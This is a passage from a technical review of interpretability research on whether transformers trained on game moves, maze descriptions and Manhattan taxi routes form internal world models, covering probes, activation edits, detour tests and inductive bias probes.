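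If the network uses this representation, its predictions should now fit the edited board, even though the transcript is the same. If the edited board has eight legal moves, for example, the experimenters take the model's eight most probable moves and count the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 test cases, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without an edit. Each wrong move counts as two errors, one for the illegal move chosen and one for the legal move left out, so at least 94 percent of the edits must have produced no errors.

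The average was even lower, 0.06 errors compared with 2.59, on 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce. The model could not have learned these boards from its training games, so this is good evidence that it applies something like the rules of Othello to its internal board, at least for single moves.

The edit is much simpler when the probe's labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty". Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's direction for one of these labels to the activations at each layer. Changing a disc's color this way left an average of 0.10 errors and erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with about 2.7 without an edit. The method worked only when they edited enough layers, possibly because the network otherwise restores the old board from information in earlier layers.

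The model's board representation does not explain everything the model does. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where all 64 squares first become readable with the layer where the model's top moves are first all legal. From about the middle of the game, the moves often become legal at an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable. As the board fills up, most empty squares become legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the board representation still changed the moves correctly in these late positions, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988, which suggests that the model has more than one way to find a move. Others have since argued that Othello-GPT relies largely on heuristics.

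All these edits test the network on the task it was trained for, choosing legal moves. They don't show whether it would use the same board for a new task, which fine-tuning experiments examine.

### Two Othello models under harder tests

In their 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues applied their compression and distinction metrics to both of the original Othello models. They also tested the models with detours, which replace the model's chosen move with a different legal move at random points in a game. An adversarial detour uses the legal move that the model ranks lowest. A game counts as valid only if the model never plays an illegal move.

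| Test | Championship model | Synthetic model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compression | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction precision | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Valid games with no detours | 100% | 100% |
| Valid games, 1% chance of a random detour at each move | 66% | 99% |
| Valid games, 10% chance of a random detour | 5% | 97% |
| Valid games, 10% chance of an adversarial detour | 1% | 99% |

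The synthetic model passes every test, which is the strongest evidence here that a transformer can learn a robust world model from transcripts alone. This result also fits well with the successful edits. The championship model fails almost completely. At a detour rate of 1 percent, more than half of all 60-move games would contain no detour, so the model seems to have failed in most of the games that did contain one.

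Vafa and colleagues write that the two models perform similarly on the older tests (the next-token test and the probe). The original figures only partly support this. The championship model's top move was illegal about 500 times as often as the other model's, and the probe misread about six squares per board instead of one. The championship model's error rate of 5.17 percent also adds up over a whole game. If errors were independent, it would get through 60 moves without an illegal one only about 4 percent of the time, which is close to its score with frequent detours. The older tests did detect the difference, but it looks small when the result is given as nearly 95 percent legal moves.

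The championship model's perfect score without detours is probably less impressive than it looks. In the taxi version of this test, the model always took its top choice. If Vafa and colleagues used the same method for Othello, the model would have played the same familiar game every time.

The championship model's much worse scores are harder to explain. It learned from about one 180th as many games, and those games were of a different kind. The compression and distinction tests also used boards from simulated random games, which resemble the synthetic model's training data but not the championship model's. The championship model could represent all boards poorly, or it could represent the boards that good players reach decently and the rest poorly. The probe results suggest that its representation is weaker even on familiar games.

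### Chess and the size of the training set

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) notes that editing had worked on the Othello model trained on synthetic games but had given poor results on the one trained on human championship games. He suspected that the championship set was too small. Chess offers far more human games, so he trained two transformers on 16 million of them from the website Lichess. The larger one has 16 layers and 50 million parameters, and 99.8 percent of its moves were legal.

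Linear probes identified the contents of 99.6 percent of squares in the larger model, compared with 74.7 percent in an untrained network. Karvonen then picked a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations. Before the edit, only 40.5 percent of the model's moves were legal on a board without the piece, mostly because the model still moved the missing piece. The edit raised this share to 92.0 percent, although it could blur the positions of other pieces. When Karvonen searched for the best edit strength for each move, the share rose to about 98 percent.

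So a network does not need to train on random games to form a board representation that affects its moves. This weakens the idea that human games are themselves the problem, but Karvonen did not run the compression or detour tests, and chess is a different game.

Balogh and Jelasity found that the board encoded in a chess model's last layer had little influence on its moves. Karvonen edited the board in one layer at a time in his smaller, eight-layer model. Editing the fifth layer made 85.5 percent of moves legal on the changed board. Editing the last layer gave 42.5 percent, hardly more than the 41.0 percent without any edit. If other chess models work the same way, a test of the last layer would miss the model's earlier use of the board.

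The chess models also encoded how skilled the players were, and this may explain one apparent case of brittleness. The larger model scored 69.6 percent against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from the normal starting position, but only 16.7 percent after 20 random opening moves. A probe for player skill classified 99.4 percent of the random openings as played by weak players. When Karvonen added a direction for high skill to the activations, the score after random openings rose to 43.2 percent. Part of the drop therefore came from the model continuing the game as a weak player would, although it could still play better. An observer who saw only its moves could easily have blamed its representation of the board.

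### Mazes and an edit that failed for another reason

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), Spies, Edwards and colleagues trained transformers to find a path through small mazes. The input lists every open connection between neighboring cells, followed by the start and the goal. The two models they examined solved 96.6 and 94.3 percent of mazes.

Earlier researchers had tried to edit maze connections with linear probes and failed. One possible obstacle is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has independent directions, so the features partly overlap. Spies and colleagues therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. It learns these features without labels from the experimenter.

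The second model represented each connection with a single feature. The first model, which was more accurate, used two features, one specific to the connection and one that appeared for all connections. This probably explains the earlier failures, because a direction from a linear probe would have changed both features at once.

Spies and colleagues then switched connection features on and off. In the first model, adding a connection led to the expected path in 35 percent of cases, while removing one never worked. Each maze in the removal test had one more connection than the model could handle, so the model failed before any edit. The failed removals therefore don't show that the model doesn't use this part of its maze. The model used learned position codes and could not cope with inputs longer than those in training. Learned position codes may also explain why many of the chess models broke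 down after move 150.

When the experimenters added the extra connection directly to the model's activations, the model could sometimes solve a maze that it failed to solve from text. Its internal representation of the maze could handle at least some larger cases, so at least part of the cause of its failure on longer inputs lay outside the world model, in how it read the text.

### Structures learned from a prompt

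The models above each learned one fixed world during training. A large language model may also have to learn a new structure from its prompt and use it immediately. Lepori and colleagues tested this with their sequences of neighboring words, which they drew from lines as well as grids. They used four open-weight models, Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and OLMo 2 with 13 billion.

To measure whether the activations reflected the layout, they averaged the activations for each word i over recent text to get a vector hᵢ, and computed

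energy = (sum of ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over neighboring words) / (sum of ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over all pairs).

A low value means that neighbors on the grid have similar activations. A second measure was how closely distances between activations matched distances on the grid. By both measures, the match generally improved as the sequence got longer.

In the first experiment, the models only had to name a valid next word. They did this reliably when the sequence was at the start of their own reply and they could simply continue it. They struggled when the same kind of sequence was in the user's message and they had to begin a new reply, and longer sequences didn't help. Yet the models encoded the layout about equally well in both cases, if anything slightly better in the second. So a short interruption made the encoded information much less useful to them.

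The second experiment, which Lepori and colleagues call adaptive world modeling, adds a rule such as "go two cells down". When the rule was to go only one step, a model could ignore it and pick a word it had seen next to the new word. That strategy would work a little over half the time on a line, 33.3 percent of the time on a 4-by-4 grid and 31.2 percent on a 5-by-5 grid.

For the one-step rule, the models' accuracy of about 40 percent on the smaller grid is therefore hardly better than this shortcut's. But the shortcut doesn't work for the two-step rule, and choosing at random among the 16 words would be right only about 6 percent of the time, so the models seem likely to use the layout to some extent there. This is consistent with Lepori and colleagues' conclusion that the representations are "largely inert" rather than entirely inert.

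Lepori and colleagues also found that the activations reflected the grid less faithfully when the words appeared in the examples of the rule than when they appeared in the original sequence. Part of the problem may therefore be that the layout carries over poorly to the examples, where the models need it, and not only that the models ignore a sound representation. The researchers define "inert" in causal terms but did not edit any activations. They infer from the models' errors that the layout is not used, so their evidence is less direct than the evidence from the Othello and chess edits.

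### Reasoning models

Reasoning models might get around this problem by putting the structure into words. Lepori and colleagues gave the second task to four of them: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. Some did markedly better than the open-weight models on lines, but accuracy collapsed on grids. Hints about the size of the grid and the kind of rule improved the results but did not make them perfect.

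When the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, both Gemini models scored at or near 100 percent, so they could apply the rule. They were less reliable when asked to describe the structure behind a sequence, even though the grading accepted any answer that mentioned a grid of the right size. This suggests that much of the difficulty was in working out the layout or in making it available for an answer. Lepori and colleagues could not see the models' activations, so they couldn't tell which was responsible.

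Longer reasoning did not always help, either. Gemini 2.5 Pro often did worse when the experimenters restricted its intermediate steps, but Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did much better at naming the next word without any. Lepori and colleagues speculate that Flash then had to rely on its activations, which may have represented the layout better than its written reasoning did. All four systems date from 2025 and have successors, so these scores are weak evidence about what the strongest current models can do.

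## The Manhattan taxi model: a wrong map or a map wrongly used

The second premise in the case for brittleness is that models turn out to track the state poorly when tests measure more than accuracy. The best-known evidence comes from the Manhattan taxi models that Vafa and colleagues trained for their 2024 paper. These models nearly always choose legal turns, but maps drawn from their routes look little like Manhattan. In a September 2026 preprint, Beckmann and colleagues examined the activations of the most robust taxi model and found an accurate map of the city. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because the taxi models differ greatly from one another.

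### One city and three kinds of route

Vafa and colleagues started from records of taxi rides in early 2014, which give pickup and drop-off points but not the route between them. They matched each point to the nearest intersection in a graph of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. A street is a one-way link between neighboring intersections, so a two-way block counts as two streets. Each street has one of eight compass directions, and no two streets leave an intersection in the same direction, so a starting point and a list of directions determine a route. Each state is a pair of an intersection and a destination, which gives about 21 million states.

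Each training sequence gives the origin and destination, lists the turns (N, NW, E and so on) and finishes with an end token. The sequences contain no coordinates, so a model has to learn from the turns alone how the intersections connect.

Vafa's team generated the missing routes in three ways. For the first set, they computed the shortest path for each taxi ride. For the second, they imitated traffic by adding a random delay to every street, then recomputed the paths with 50 different sets of delays. For the third, they started at a random intersection, picked streets at random for up to 100 steps, and used the endpoint as the destination, so these routes meander.

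| Training set | Routes | Tokens | Parameters of the model | Layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 120 million | 89 million | 12 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 1.7 billion | 1.5 billion | 48 |
| Random walks | 91 million | 4.7 billion | 1.5 billion | 48 |

All the models use the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The researchers trained two sizes on each training set and analyzed the one that did better on unseen routes.

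### Scores from the models' outputs

For new pairs of origin and destination, all three models produced a valid route 96 to 99 percent of the time. The shortest-path model found the true shortest path in 97 percent of cases. But the compression and distinction metrics, which test whether a model treats histories alike exactly when they lead to the same state, gave much lower scores:

| Test | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
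| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next-token test | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probe for the current intersection | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model distinguishes states almost perfectly, but for half the states it treats two routes to the same place differently. The other two models do badly on all three newer metrics.

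The metrics are somewhat unfair to those two models. Vafa and colleagues built the test histories from random walks, which rarely resemble the direct routes that these models learned from. The models also learned to give low probability to legal turns that lead away from the destination, so the probability cutoff can count these turns as rejected. Some of the low scores may therefore come from these two effects rather than from gaps in what the models learned about the streets.

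### The map drawn from the routes

To make the problem visible, Vafa and colleagues had each model generate a route for each of 6,400 random pairs of origin and destination, and wrote a program that draws the map these routes imply.

The program keeps the real intersections and follows the routes one at a time. As long as the turns are legal, it draws real streets. When a route takes a turn where no street exists, the program invents one. The new street leads to whichever intersection within a set distance (half a mile in the main version) lets the program follow the most of the route's remaining turns. The program abandons a route if the current intersection already has its maximum number of streets, or if the route ends in the wrong place.

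Even the random-walk model's map is tangled. Some streets labeled northwest run east, and others could exist only as flyovers above the rest of the city. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), Vafa describes getting one map of Manhattan when he turns right and a completely different one when he turns left.

A few random slips in otherwise correct routes might also produce a messy map, so the researchers tested this. About 20 percent of the random-walk model's routes were invalid, and they changed the label of one turn in the same share of a set of correct routes. The map built from this set was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model does not simply have the right world model and make a few transcription errors.

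The control rules out isolated slips of that kind, but not a model that has a correct map and sometimes loses track of its position. If a single label changes, the rest of the route still fits the original streets, and the program can account for the change with a short link to the next intersection. If the model loses track of its position, its later turns may fit a different part of the city, and the program has to draw a long street to somewhere those turns work. A model with a correct map could therefore produce much of the tangle by occasionally losing track of its position.

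Many of the invalid routes also contain no illegal turn. When Beckmann and colleagues had the random-walk model generate rides of this kind, it reached the destination on 81 percent of pairs and made an illegal move on 8.5 percent of rides. The remaining rides, more than half of the failures, stopped in the wrong place or ran out of moves, so they add no false streets to the drawing.

### Detours

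To see whether the low scores matter in practice, Vafa and colleagues gave the taxi models the same random and adversarial detours as the Othello models, always keeping the destination within reach. The share of valid routes, by how many turns the detours replaced, was:

| Model | Type of detour | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest paths | random | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
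| Shortest paths | adversarial | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | random | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | adversarial | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |
| Random walks | adversarial | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

The shortest-path model is even more fragile than it appears from the 1 percent column. Its training routes average about 38 turns, and at a 1 percent detour rate about 68 percent of routes that long would contain no detour. The model completed 66 to 69 percent of its routes, so it seems to have failed on nearly every route with at least one detour.

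Public accounts gave this result a broader meaning. MIT EECS quotes Vafa as saying that closing 1 percent of the streets cuts accuracy from nearly 100 percent to 67 percent. The paper's experiment replaces 1 percent of the turns rather than closing streets. The random-walk model isn't affected at that rate, and it still completes 93 percent of routes when half of its turns are adversarial detours.

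The performance of the large model trained on random walks drops only when detours replace three out of four turns, and the size of that drop is uncertain. Beckmann and colleagues used the same adversarial rule on 10,000 pairs and got valid routes about 63 percent of the time instead of 51. Teoh and colleagues trained a smaller network on the same random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. At the highest rate of random detours, it completed 85 percent of routes, compared with 74 percent for the large model.

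### A map in the activations

Beckmann and colleagues began by looking for the model's current position. For each intersection v, they averaged the activations from many visits to get c_v and subtracted the overall average c̄:

u_v = c_v − c̄.

Averaging the activations at each intersection gives that intersection its own direction in activation space. The position in a new ride can then be read by finding the intersection whose average is closest to the current activations. At layer 18 of the random-walk model, this method identified the right intersection 99.7 percent of the time. For 99.6 percent of individual intersections, accuracy was at least 90 percent. The same averages worked across thousands of new rides, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that this model has a different map for every turn.

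Next, they tested whether the model uses this code with an edit they call teleportation. They chose two intersections, X and T, each one move from the destination but in different directions. After a short ride took the taxi to X, they subtracted 1.5 times u_X from the activations at layer 11 and added 1.5 times u_T. If the model uses the code, it should then choose the move that leads from T to the destination. It did so in 93 percent of 200 test cases. It never did so without an edit, and it did so in only 8 percent of cases when the edit used the directions of random intersections. In a larger test, the edit worked more than half the time for 94 percent of intersections.

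A map has to show how intersections connect, as well as where they are. The first evidence that the model represents these connections comes from legal moves. When the researchers fed an intersection's average activations through the model's output layer, the moves with more than 1 percent probability were exactly the legal ones for 99.4 percent of intersections.

Two further tests check whether the model tracks where each move leads. In the steering test, the researchers add an intersection's direction to the activations, give the model a move, and measure which intersection's signal grows most. The correct next intersection came first for 76.6 percent of streets and was among the top five for 93.3 percent. In the probing test, they train one linear probe per compass direction to predict, from the activations during a ride, which intersection a move in that direction would reach. At intersections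 left out of their training, the probes were right 89.2 percent of the time.

The evidence for streets is thus good but weaker than that for intersections. The probing test shows that the connections are readable, but not that the model uses them. The steering test intervenes on the model, but its results are erratic. In a smaller network that Beckmann and colleagues trained themselves, the top-five steering score fell from 59 to 32 percent late in training while the probing score rose from 72 to 83 percent. They now treat success on the steering test as good evidence that a model represents streets, but draw no conclusion from failure.

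### Keeping track of position and finding the way

The model keeps a running estimate of its position and updates it at each turn, though it could in principle retrace the whole list of moves every time. On rides of about 30 moves, erasing the position information from earlier points reduced decoding accuracy from 99.8 to 14.8 percent, while erasing the information about which moves it had made left accuracy at 99.0 percent. When the researchers kept only the last six positions, accuracy was 91.7 percent, so the model draws mainly on recent positions.

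The model heads toward the destination using what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. They sorted points in many rides into 16 groups by the direction of the destination, averaged the activations in each group, and combined the averages to define a two-dimensional plane. The angle of the current activations in this plane gives the destination's direction, with a median error of about 18 degrees. When they set the angle themselves, the taxi went roughly in the direction they chose.

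Removing the compass cut the model's success rate from 94 to 23 percent for destinations 18 to 32 moves away, but more than 99 percent of its moves were still legal. Making legal moves and reaching a destination therefore depend on different information in the network, and a single score for whether a model "has a map" would mix up the two abilities.

### How an accurate map leads to an illegal turn

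The problem starts with superposition, the overlap between features that also complicated the maze edits. The model represents more than 4,500 intersections in 1,600 dimensions, and most of the variation among the intersections lies in just 244 of those dimensions. On average, an intersection's direction is only 48 degrees from its nearest neighbor's, so a signal for one intersection also partly activates others.

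A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the activations contain the true intersection's direction with strength w, and a wrong intersection's direction is at an angle θ to it. The wrong intersection's score is then about

w cos θ + n,

where n is the noise that happens to lie along the wrong direction. The wrong intersection comes out ahead if n is greater than w(1 − cos θ). At 48 degrees, cos θ is about 0.67. A signal with a strength of 400 therefore leads by about 130, while one with a strength of 200 leads by only about 65. Beckmann and colleagues measured typical noise of about 50 to 60 along a single direction. With thousands of directions to choose from, some wrong intersection can easily overtake a weak signal.

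The signal is weakest on rides that are rare in training. It fades as the destination gets farther away and the route gets less predictable, while noise grows with the number of moves. Training rides started a median of 9 moves from their destination. The median was 32 in what Beckmann and colleagues call the stress test, the set of pairs of starting points and destinations used to draw the maps. Only 0.1 percent of training situations were at least 60 moves into a ride and still at least 20 moves from the destination. In the stress test, 5.4 percent were, and they accounted for 57 percent of the illegal moves.

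Detours cause problems in the same way. A single forced turn doesn't noticeably disturb the position signal. But the turn the model ranks lowest almost always leads away from the destination, so repeatedly forcing such turns takes the taxi on a long, improbable route far from where it was headed.

Once a wrong intersection has the strongest signal, the model favors the moves that are legal there. If one of those moves doesn't exist at the taxi's real position, the model may make an illegal turn. The researchers reproduced this by weakening the signal and adding noise on rides that had been going well. They also pushed the activations toward a particular wrong intersection, which made the top move illegal in up to 48 percent of cases. All of those moves were legal at that wrong intersection.

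They sorted the illegal moves into four main types:

| Failure | State of the position signal | Share in the stress test | Share with adversarial detours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fatal slip | An overlapping wrong intersection is strongest | 24.7% | 32.7% |
| Silent slip | The true intersection is strongest, but wrong ones still promote an illegal turn | 23.9% | 9.0% |
| Full corruption | An almost unrelated intersection is strongest | 28.7% | 49.0% |
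| Give-up slip | The signal is noisy and the model is also close to stopping early | 16.2% | 9.2% |

Clearing the noise from the position code removed between 63 and 90 percent of the probability on illegal moves in the stress test, depending on the type of failure. The position code is therefore clearly involved in the errors, but overlap between neighboring directions explains only some of them. In full corruption, the most common type of failure in both tests, the true signal is so weak that the strongest wrong intersection hardly overlaps with it. Beckmann and colleagues can say when the signal weakens but can only partly explain why. For example, changing only the destination from near to far weakened the signal in about 87 percent of cases, and what purpose this weakening serves is unclear.

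### Grouping intersections by their legal moves

Most slips do no harm, because the model places intersections with the same legal moves close together in its activations. The city's intersections have 104 distinct sets of legal moves among them. The direction for 91 percent of intersections is closer to the average direction for its own set than to the average for any other. Each average includes the intersection being tested, which makes the match easier for very small groups. Beckmann and colleagues call this close placement affordance packing, after "affordance," a term for an action that a situation allows. A grouping of states by their legal next moves is also called a next-token partition.

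Suppose the taxi is at an intersection where it can go north or east, and the model confuses it with another intersection that also allows north and east. Either move will be legal. When a mistake like this was harmless, the two intersections typically allowed exactly the same moves, but when it was fatal, they typically shared only a third of them. Having the same legal moves ensures only that the next move is legal, because going north from the two places leads to different intersections. After that, the model has to work out the taxi's position from its recent moves. In the stress test, it did so within five moves about two thirds of the time.

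Beckmann and colleagues also tracked how the map develops in a smaller model over 300,000 training steps. After 3,000 steps, the model represented the full set of legal moves correctly for 98 percent of intersections, but only 22 percent of intersections could be decoded with at least 90 percent accuracy. By the end, that share was 99.6 percent, and most of the grouping by legal moves remained. A model can therefore group states by their legal moves and still tell apart the states within a group. Early in training, the model did well on legal moves but was much less reliable on long rides. At step 10,000, 99 percent of the legal-move sets were right, but only about half of the stress rides stayed on real streets.

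### Supplying the right position

If the map is sound and the position signal is the weak point, then strengthening that signal should improve the model's driving. Beckmann and colleagues tested this by adding the true intersection's direction to the activations after every move:

| Test of the random-walk model | Without the repair | With the repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stress rides with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
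| Successful rides with adversarial detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 |

The repair prevents about two thirds of the illegal rides in the stress test, but only about a quarter of the detour failures and a third of the compression failures. Some of the remaining failures may come from noise, which the repair doesn't remove. Others could come from gaps in the map itself, which the steering test doesn't rule out.

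The repair also relies on a separate program that follows the taxi on the real map and supplies its correct position at each step. The improvement shows that later layers can make good use of a correct position, but not that the model could find that position by itself. A model that loses track of the taxi's position is unreliable for directions around a closed street, however good its map is.

A comparison with smaller networks further supports the distinction between the map and the position. One trained for longer on the same random walks represents intersections about as accurately as the large model, but it loses its position about a third as often and does better in the stress and detour tests. Yet its compression score, 0.523, is almost the same. Teoh and colleagues reported 0.65 for their model of this type, so the score seems to depend on details of how researchers run the test.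 The score can also make a poor model look better than it is. Very early in the training run that Beckmann and colleagues tracked, fewer than 2 percent of the model's stress rides stayed on real streets, but it scored 0.404 because it made the same wrong predictions after both routes.

The original result still holds, because the random-walk model fails to recover the world in the sense that Vafa and colleagues defined. But the evidence from its activations undermines the further inference that illegal routes and a tangled drawing show an incoherent map inside the model.

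### The models trained on shortest paths

The good map is found only in models trained on random walks. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measures to all three of the original models:

| Measure | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where teleportation works in most cases | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
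| Correct next intersection in the probing test | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections with the exact set of legal moves | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Typical error when steering the goal compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |

The variety of the routes is a likely explanation for the gap between the last two columns. Random walks take every legal turn from an intersection, including the ones a sensible driver would avoid. Model size cannot explain the gap, because those models have the same design. The total amount of training cannot explain it either, because the noisy-path model processed about 8.4 billion tokens in five passes through its data, while the random-walk model processed 4.7 billion in one pass.

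The first row can be consistent with the probe scores of 0.91 and 0.92 that Vafa and colleagues reported for the same models. A probe score is the share of examples the probe gets right, while the first row counts the intersections that reach a threshold. If a method read 13 percent of intersections perfectly and the rest with 89 percent accuracy, it would be right about 90 percent of the time, but only 13 percent of intersections would pass. Busy intersections also appear in more examples, so reading them accurately can raise a probe's score without much changing the number of intersections that pass.

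The reading method matters as well. On the shortest-path model, a linear probe identified the current intersection in 92.3 percent of new cases, which agrees with the original result, while the averaging method identified it in only 53.9 percent. So the model does encode its position on familiar routes, but in a form that the averages capture badly. It may represent the same intersection differently on different routes, which would also fit its poor compression score. But being able to read the model's position again did not guarantee that the model would respond to an edit of that position. Teleportation succeeded 20.5 percent of the time with the probe's directions, compared with 35.5 percent with the averages.

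Of the three faults that can look like a missing world model, these two models come closest to the first, failure to represent the state. That description fits only partly, because they encode their position on familiar routes and a rough but usable estimate of where the destination is. The main thing they lack is a usable record of the streets and legal moves away from those routes, and a single detour usually exposes this. The second premise holds for both models.

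The random-walk model can represent the state but mainly fails to use it reliably. Its map has the intersections and most of the streets in place, but on long, unusual rides the model fails to work out its current position from the route so far. At the worst moments, the position signal almost disappears, and for a few moves the model hardly represents the state. The premise has to be narrower for this model, which tracks the state very well on ordinary rides but loses it on rare ones.

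Neither study tests for the remaining fault, in which a model uses a state for one task but does not reuse it for another. On a detour, the taxi model is still doing the task it learned in training, choosing the next turn toward a destination.

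## Inductive bias: whether a model reuses the state when it learns a new task

The third premise in the case for brittleness is that poor tracking makes models fail when the task or the situation changes. A change of task is easier to test, because an experimenter can keep the world the same and ask a new question about it. For example, an experimenter could fine-tune an Othello-playing network to report which player has more discs. If the network already computes the board state from the transcript and can reuse that state, a few examples should be enough. If it finds its moves in some other way, it will have to learn much of the new task from scratch.

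The 2025 paper by Vafa and colleagues uses this idea to build a general test called an inductive bias probe. One of the researchers explains in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that a model would need to "have a world model to adapt to any possible task".

### What a few examples leave open

A few examples never determine what a learner should predict for new inputs. According to David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem, no learning method does better on average than any other if any rule at all could have produced the examples. A method can only do well on the kinds of rule it tends to adopt, and this tendency is its inductive bias.

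A world model also narrows the choice of rules to those in which the answer depends only on the state. A chess player who learns that a position is lost knows it is lost whatever order of moves led to it. A network that has learned chess and reuses what it learned should generalize the same way.

To test this, Vafa and colleagues give every state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 histories, each paired with the label of the state it leads to. Then they record what the fine-tuned model predicts for other histories. They repeat this with 100 sets of random labels, starting from a fresh copy each time. The test measures whether the model treats histories alike when they lead to the same state and differently when they don't. It doesn't measure accuracy, because the labels are arbitrary.

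Let φ(x) be the state that history x leads to, and let m(x) be the fine-tuned model's prediction for x. The two scores are averages over pairs of histories and over the 100 datasets:

R-IB = probability that m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′)

D-IB = 1 − probability that m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

R-IB measures the bias toward respecting state, and D-IB the bias toward distinguishing state. They resemble the compression and distinction metrics, but they measure how a model learns a new task instead of which moves it accepts. Neither depends on how the network encodes the state. The choice of labels that decided whether linear probes could read the Othello board doesn't affect them, because they use only whether two boards are the same.

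### Four histories and two positions

Suppose a counter starts at the left end of a line, at position 1. R moves it one place to the right, and S leaves it where it is. The histories RS and SR both end at position 2, while RRS and RSR end at position 3. Each position gets a random label, and a learner sees the labels of RS and RSR only. The table gives the scores of four possible learners, counting all four histories:

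| Learner | Same label for the same position | Same label for different positions | R-IB | D-IB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goes by the position | 100% | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Goes by the last letter | 50% | 75% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always answers 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Flips a coin every time | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The learner that goes by the last letter gives RRS the same label as RS, because both end in S. It labels both of its examples correctly, so only its predictions for the other two histories show that it ignores the position.

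Even the learner that relies on the position scores only 0.5 on D-IB, because two different positions receive the same random label half the time. A perfect score in the published results is 1, so Vafa and colleagues must have rescaled the scores. Their appendix mentions a rescaling but gives no formula. It also describes 0 as perfect and 1 as random guessing, which contradicts both the results table and the appendix's remark that larger values are better.

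The most likely rescaling doubles D-IB and replaces R-IB with 2 × R-IB − 1. This would explain published values that the formulas above can't produce, such as a D-IB of 0.99 on Othello. With only two labels and many different boards, little more than half of all pairs can have different predictions, so D-IB without rescaling can't be much higher than 0.5.

On this scale, the learner that goes by the position gets 1 on both scores. The coin flipper gets 0 on R-IB but a perfect 1 on D-IB, so a high D-IB means little by itself. It helps to add the two scores. If a is the share of same-state pairs that get the same prediction, and b is that share for different-state pairs, then

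R-IB + D-IB = 1 + 2(a − b).

The sum is 1 for a learner whose predictions are unrelated to the state and 2 for a perfect learner. The sums and percentages below assume this rescaling.

Vafa and colleagues also have a version for numerical answers, which they use in an experiment on planetary orbits. It measures how well the prediction for one input can stand in for the prediction for another across all the datasets:

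I(x, x′) = − min over h of the average of ℓ(h(m(x)), m(x′)),

where ℓ is the size of the error and h is a conversion chosen from a fixed family. They compare the result with that of an oracle, a learner that knows the true states. R-IB and D-IB are special cases of this measure.

### Results for five kinds of network

Vafa and colleagues tested a transformer, an RNN, an LSTM, Mamba and Mamba-2. Unlike the transformer, the other four keep a running summary of fixed size and update it with each token. They trained each network on random walks along a line and, separately, on 20 million games of Othello. For comparison, they also tested networks without this training, which started from random weights and learned only from the small labeled datasets.

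On a line with five positions, every pretrained network's top prediction was always a legal move. But staying put is legal at every position, so a network that always predicted "stay" would match this result. On Othello, the top prediction was legal between 99.2 and 99.9 percent of the time.

The inductive bias scores were much lower. Each cell gives the untrained network's score, then the pretrained network's:

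| Network | Line of five positions, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RNN | 0.346, 0.574 | 0.749, 0.803 | 0.228, 0.632 | 0.990, 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.456, 0.782 | 0.718, 0.921 | 0.438, 0.563 | 0.681, 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.268, 0.483 | 0.742, 0.677 | 0.708, 0.703 | 0.843, 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.260, 0.571 | 0.771, 0.866 | 0.303, 0.682 | 0.929, 0.728 |
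| Mamba-2 | 0.244, 0.617 | 0.785, 0.864 | 0.468, 0.653 | 0.896, 0.694 |

On the line, pretraining helped every network. The LSTM did best, giving the same label to 89 percent of pairs at the same position and 54 percent of pairs at different positions. A perfect learner would score 100 and 50. The transformer did worst, with 74 and 66 percent. All the networks scored well with two positions, and their scores fell as Vafa and colleagues added positions up to five. Even five positions make a very small world, so the transformer's result is poor. The transformer may do worse than the others because it doesn't have to compress the past into a running summary.

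Vafa and colleagues write that all five networks do worse on Othello than on the line, which is true of D-IB but not of R-IB, where four of the five score higher on Othello. They conclude that the networks "don't use the board as an inductive bias on new tasks".

The transformer did no better after pretraining than before. Both versions gave the same label to about 85 percent of pairs with the same board, but the pretrained one also gave the same label to 69 percent of pairs with different boards, compared with 58 percent for the untrained one. Pretraining seems to have made it apply the same label too broadly. The RNN and Mamba improved, with sums rising from 1.22 to 1.43 and from 1.23 to 1.41, while the LSTM and Mamba-2 changed little.

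### A learner that ignores the colors

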